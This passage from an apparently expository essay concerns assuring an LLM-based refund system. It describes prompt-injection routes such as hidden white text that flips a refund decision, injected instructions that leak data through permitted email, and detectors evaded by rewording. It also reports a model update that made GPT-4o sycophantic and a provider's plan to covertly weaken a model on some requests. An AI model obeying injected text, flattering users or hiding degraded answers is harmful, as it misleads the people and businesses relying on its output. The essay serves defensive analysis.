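It could instead reduce the models' influence to a single yes or no and take the amount from the shop's records. Costa and colleagues think one bit is unlikely to carry an attack. For a refund, though, that bit is the whole decision, and hidden text that turns a "no" into a "yes" gets the owner of a working kettle 40 euros. The restriction limits the loss on each claim to the price of the item, but it may not reduce the number of wrong payments, which is what R3 limits.

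### What restrictions leave open

The white text belongs to a wider class of attacks that send the wrong content through a permitted channel. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL*, an injected instruction makes a sandboxed agent put confidential data into a plausible email, and the sandbox allows the message because the agent is permitted to send email. Labels stop that attack, but not one in which the user has authorized the source. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independent systems left the same few cases unsolved, including one in which the user tells the agent to follow a document and the document directs a payment. It interprets these cases as the "semantic limit" of defenses that track information. Zheng and Yang concede that their own system has a similar limit, since the chain will preserve the mistake if a trusted component misreads an invoice.

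The measurements may also understate how much usefulness is lost. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defenses on more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo's. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed about half the tasks under attack on both benchmarks, but every defense built on GPT-4o completed far fewer on AgentDyn. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but 53.4% on AgentDyn, and the share of successful attacks rose from 1.9% to 9.0%. The refund system should lose less usefulness than these agents because its steps never vary.

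Somebody also has to write the labels and policies for information-flow control. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, which includes FIDES as an experimental feature, the developer must give each tool on a new server a description of its output format, a function that carries labels from its inputs to its outputs, and a policy (Microsoft, 2026). Some labels are rough guesses. For example, Microsoft and GitHub label everything from a private code repository as trusted, though an employee may have pasted an outsider's text into it.

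Many policies send doubtful cases to a person for approval. Microsoft warns that constant approval requests make people less vigilant. R1 depends on such approvals. If staff click "approve" on every large refund without reading it, the shop has no protection even though the system meets R1.

Adding more controls may not compensate for weak ones. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, conclude that current defenses "rarely compose". They describe a malicious document that gets a search system to select it, then biases a summary, triggers a tool call, and hides the evidence in a report. Each stage might have its own defense without any of them detecting anything unusual. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but it is consistent with Zheng and Yang's result for incomplete combinations.

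The combined protection from several filters that try to recognize bad text is especially hard to estimate. Multiplying the miss rates of three injection detectors is even less safe than multiplying the error rates of Assessor and Reviewer, because an attacker can keep rewording the white text until all three detectors miss it, and then use that wording every time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from standard cryptographic assumptions that a filter weaker than the model it guards can't reliably screen out harmful prompts and answers.

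Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend enforcing a property outside the model wherever someone can state it precisely, and never letting untrusted text authorize an action by itself. The shop can follow this advice for the 500-euro limit, the recipient of a refund and the customer records each model receives, but not for judging whether a chipped kettle is unusable. A successful injection there can still cost the shop up to the price of the kettle.

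## Keeping the claim valid when a provider changes a component

The auditor's measurements apply only to the models that answered the trial claims. If Assessor's provider installs a new model the next day, the interface stays the same and the system keeps paying refunds, but nobody has measured its new error rate. Computer scientists have worked out the exact condition under which such a replacement is harmless, but a provider's customer can't confirm that a language model meets it.

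### When a replacement is harmless

Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, asked when a program written for one type of object still works if it receives another type instead. They require that anything provable from the first type's specification also hold for the second. For each operation, let pre be the condition that must hold before the call, and post the condition that the operation ensures afterwards. Then

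pre(old) ⇒ pre(new) and post(new) ⇒ post(old)

The new component assumes no more than the old one and guarantees no less, as in the rule for replacing one contract with another.

Their example is a bag, a container that returns its elements in no particular order. A stack always returns the newest element, which a bag is also allowed to do, so a stack can replace a bag. A queue returns the oldest element. It can accept the same calls as a stack, in the same format, but a program that needs a stack will get the wrong element from a queue.

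Suppose a programmer tests a program with a "bag" that is really a stack, and the program comes to depend on getting the newest element first. If the supplier switches to a queue, the program breaks, although both versions meet the specification of a bag. The shop is in this position with Assessor. The provider specifies little beyond the form of requests and answers, and the 2% error rate is only the auditor's observation. A new model with a 10% error rate could meet the same specification.

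Wayne's shorter version of the rule is that the replacement should pass all of the original's black-box tests. The shop can apply this version, but it is weaker because the tests cover only some of the possible claims.

Liskov and Wing also require that any operations a replacement adds preserve everything that users of the original may rely on. For example, a program that treats a shared stack as a bag never calls the stack's extra operations, but another program might call them and change the contents. If a new version of Writer could remember earlier calls, the shop's requests would still work, but R2 would lose one of its premises. Since Liskov and Wing's definition covers only safety properties, even a replacement that satisfies it can break confidentiality.

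### Changes that providers have made

In the best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person would hardly notice the marks, but they can stop a program that expects only code.

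In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout, because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial but together seem to have weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with users looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

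A similar change to Reviewer would make it approve more of Assessor's mistakes. If Assessor makes 200 wrong proposals in 10,000 claims and Reviewer's miss rate rises from 8% to 12%, wrong payments increase from 16 to 24, which breaks R3.

Answers can also get worse while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the software and servers that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025:

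- A routing error sent some requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company spread its traffic.
- A configuration error sometimes made unsuitable tokens likely, so an English answer might contain Thai characters.
- A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug until engineers took the workaround out.

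Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The routing was also "sticky", so a customer who reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again. A shop could have had a far higher share of bad answers than the average.

Instructions that a provider adds around a model can also affect its performance. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed its programming tool Claude Code to keep its answers short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Customers who called the models directly were not affected.

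In the clearest case of 2026, the provider changed the component deliberately. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a system card, a document about the model's tests and safeguards. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes from the original version, Anthropic would make the model less effective on requests for help with building frontier language models, for instance by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity, and this would "not be visible to the user". The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

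After researchers protested, Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologized. It still restricts such requests but now tells the customer. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the new behavior on June 11, so "Claude Fable 5" behaved in two different ways under the same name in its first week. A refund system would almost certainly never have triggered the hidden limits, but they show that a provider may have reasons to make a model behave worse under a condition that customers can't observe, much like the condition in Srivastava's worst case.

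### Routing between models

Consecutive requests can also go to different models. Several Claude models have classifiers that decline requests on sensitive subjects, and another Claude model can then answer. According to Anthropic's support site, this switch is automatic in its apps, but customers who call the models from their own programs have to turn it on.

Routing complicates testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when evaluators tested Fable 5 through Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the questions. Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had produced each score.

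Suppose Assessor runs on such a model and a customer wants a refund for a leaking bottle of pesticide. The biology classifier might decline the request, since Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless work can trigger it. If the shop has turned on default switching, Anthropic chooses the substitute, and the shop may not have tested it on refunds. The shop can instead name up to three substitutes and test each one, or send declined claims to staff. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so the shop's code can log that name and stop any payment proposed by an untested model.

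### Detecting a change from outside

A customer can look for unannounced changes by comparing new answers with old ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The shop could apply it to Assessor as follows:

1. When the auditor approves the system, send Assessor 25 typical requests about 10 times each and store the 250 answers.
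2. Later, send the same requests and collect another 250 answers.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same request and count the positions at which both have the same token. Then calculate (average matches within the old set) + (average matches within the new set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets).
4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and repeat the calculation. If the real result is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, report a change.

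If nothing has changed, an old and a new answer match about as often as two old ones, so the result is close to zero. With samples of this size, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included quantization, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses where companies serve a model) that offered Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven of them gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published version.

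The test can detect changes unrelated to the shop's task. After Gao and colleagues briefly trained a model on programming examples, its continuations of Wikipedia articles also changed detectably. A difference in wording may also be harmless. The test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, so a shop that tests four models every week should expect about 10 false alarms a year.

Later work found the test less dependable in some settings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it had less than 20% power to detect quantization in smaller models. It also found that two honest providers can appear to serve different models when they run the same model on different software. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for such differences and looks for partial substitution, where a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate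 was at most 6.9%. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test's power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings.

Changes that affect only a small share of requests are much harder to detect. Anthropic's routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests. If those requests had been spread evenly, 250 test requests would have included two of them on average, with a 13% chance of including none. Two odd answers among 250 would barely change the averages.

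If a provider reveals token probabilities, a customer can test far more often, because each request needs only one token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints for more than four months. The researchers identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes involved models whose weights anyone can download. Two of the providers they contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims for similarly cheap monitoring when customers see only the answers.

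### Pinning, retesting and monitoring

Many providers let customers request a model by an alias, which points to whichever version the provider currently prefers, or by a pinned name, which refers to one version. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) covers both kinds of name at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Pinning is the easiest precaution, and it lets the shop decide when to move to a new model. It doesn't prevent changes caused by faulty servers or new safeguards, and it lasts only as long as the provider keeps the old version running. When DeepSeek retired V4-Flash in September 2026, it temporarily sent requests for that name to the newer V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026). The company planned to do the same with the larger V4-Pro, but Yotta Labs (2026) reports that it changed its plan before the deadline.

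Repeated tests can catch changes that pinning misses. The two-sample test doesn't need correct answers, so the shop can run it every night. Trial claims with known answers can show whether a change does harm, but only if the set includes the kinds of claims the change affects.

Monitoring uses the real claims. Suppose Reviewer normally refuses 3% of proposals and the shop handles 1,000 claims a week. The shop expects about 30 refusals, and random variation usually leaves the number between 20 and 40. If Reviewer starts approving more proposals and the number drops to 15, staff will have good reason to investigate. Counting wrong payments would not reveal this problem, because R3 allows only two per 1,000 claims and most of those go unnoticed. But refusals may also drop because customers are sending better claims, so monitoring can't establish the cause.

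### What a new Assessor changes

Suppose the shop wants to replace Assessor with a newer model. It can keep some of its safety argument and must redo the rest.

| Part of the argument | After the replacement | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | Stands | The payment code and the staff log enforce it, provided the new model gets no other way to move money |
| Checks on prices, dates and limits | Stand | Ordinary code performs them |
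| Reader's measured error rate | Stands | Reader never receives anything from Assessor |
| R2 | Stands on one condition | The new model must carry nothing over from other customers' claims |
| Assessor's probability a | Redo | It describes the old model |
| Reviewer's probability r | Redo | Reviewer now has to catch different mistakes |
| R3 | Redo | It depends on how often both models fail together |
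| Paired trials for R4 | Redo | The new model may treat equal claims differently |

Reviewer needs a new test when Assessor changes, even if Reviewer itself stays the same. Suppose the old Assessor made 200 errors in 10,000 claims and Reviewer missed 8% of them, so 16 wrong payments went out. The new Assessor makes only 100 errors, but it is built on the same model as Reviewer, so Reviewer misses 60% of them. The shop now makes 60 wrong payments, nearly four times as many as before.

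A full retest of R3 with 1,500 trial claims takes 125 hours of staff time. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year. At that pace, the shop would spend 625 hours a year on one model. It can save much of this by running the new Assessor alongside the old one:

1. Leave the old version in charge of payments, under its pinned name.
2. Read what the provider has published about the new version's tools, memory and data storage, and give it no access that the old one lacked.
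3. Send both versions the same forms from recent claims, and let a program find the claims on which they propose different amounts.
4. Run the new proposals for those claims through Reviewer and the payment code, with transfers switched off, and have staff judge the payments.
5. Repeat the paired trials for R2 and R4.
6. Switch over, and keep the old version available for as long as the provider allows.

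Where both versions propose the same amount, Reviewer receives the same input as before, so the risk of a wrong payment doesn't change. The new rate of wrong payments is therefore at most

(old rate) + (share of claims where the proposals differ and the new payment is wrong)

If the versions differ on 2% of 3,000 claims, staff judge only 60 payments, which takes five hours. If all 60 are right, the second term is at most 0.1% by the rule of three. The old rate must also be at most 0.1% for the sum to stay within R3, and the auditor needed 3,000 clean trials to show that, not 1,500. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so the auditor can have only 90% confidence in the sum. The limits also add up with every replacement, so the next new version will require a full test.

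This plan requires the provider to give notice before it replaces Assessor. If the shop discovers the replacement afterward, it has no old version to compare with the new one or fall back on. The safest response is then to send every claim to staff until the tests are finished, so the shop needs enough staff to do that.

### What providers have to disclose

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for companies that build the models into their own AI systems, and to keep that documentation up to date. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2, 2026.

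The minimum content listed in Annex XII includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and release date, its architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The documentation must also give customers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

The shop could not write Assessor's contract from this list. The list doesn't give error rates or describe the inputs on which they hold, though a supplier must state such conditions for a chip sold as a safety element out of context. It also doesn't require the provider to announce changes in advance, keep the old version running during a retest, or explain what carries over between calls. Knowing the number of parameters doesn't help the auditor with any of the four requirements.

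Article 25 goes further for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. It requires the company responsible for such a system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Refund decisions are not on the list, so the shop will have to negotiate for similar terms, and small customers have little bargaining power.

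### Secrecy and notice

Providers have several reasons to disclose less than customers want, including trade secrets, which the Act explicitly protects. A full account of how a provider trained Assessor could help its competitors. But the shop mostly needs details that reveal very little, such as the date of a change and the name of the new version.

Security is a stronger reason. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one, it said, can be narrower and ready sooner. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to catch up in AI. Critics replied that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't (Fortune, 2026). The shop can accept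 secrecy about what triggers a safeguard, since a customer hiding white text in an email would benefit from knowing that too. But the shop has to know when a safeguard has altered an answer, or it will treat a deliberately weakened answer as Assessor's best judgment.

Providers also want freedom to improve their models, and sometimes they have to act quickly. When OpenAI saw that GPT-4o was flattering users, it changed the model's instructions late on a Sunday and began restoring the previous version the next day. A rule requiring 30 days' notice for every change would have kept the flattering model in service for another month. A contract could allow emergency repairs with immediate notice and require advance notice only for planned changes. OpenAI has since committed to announcing even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT, along with their known limitations.
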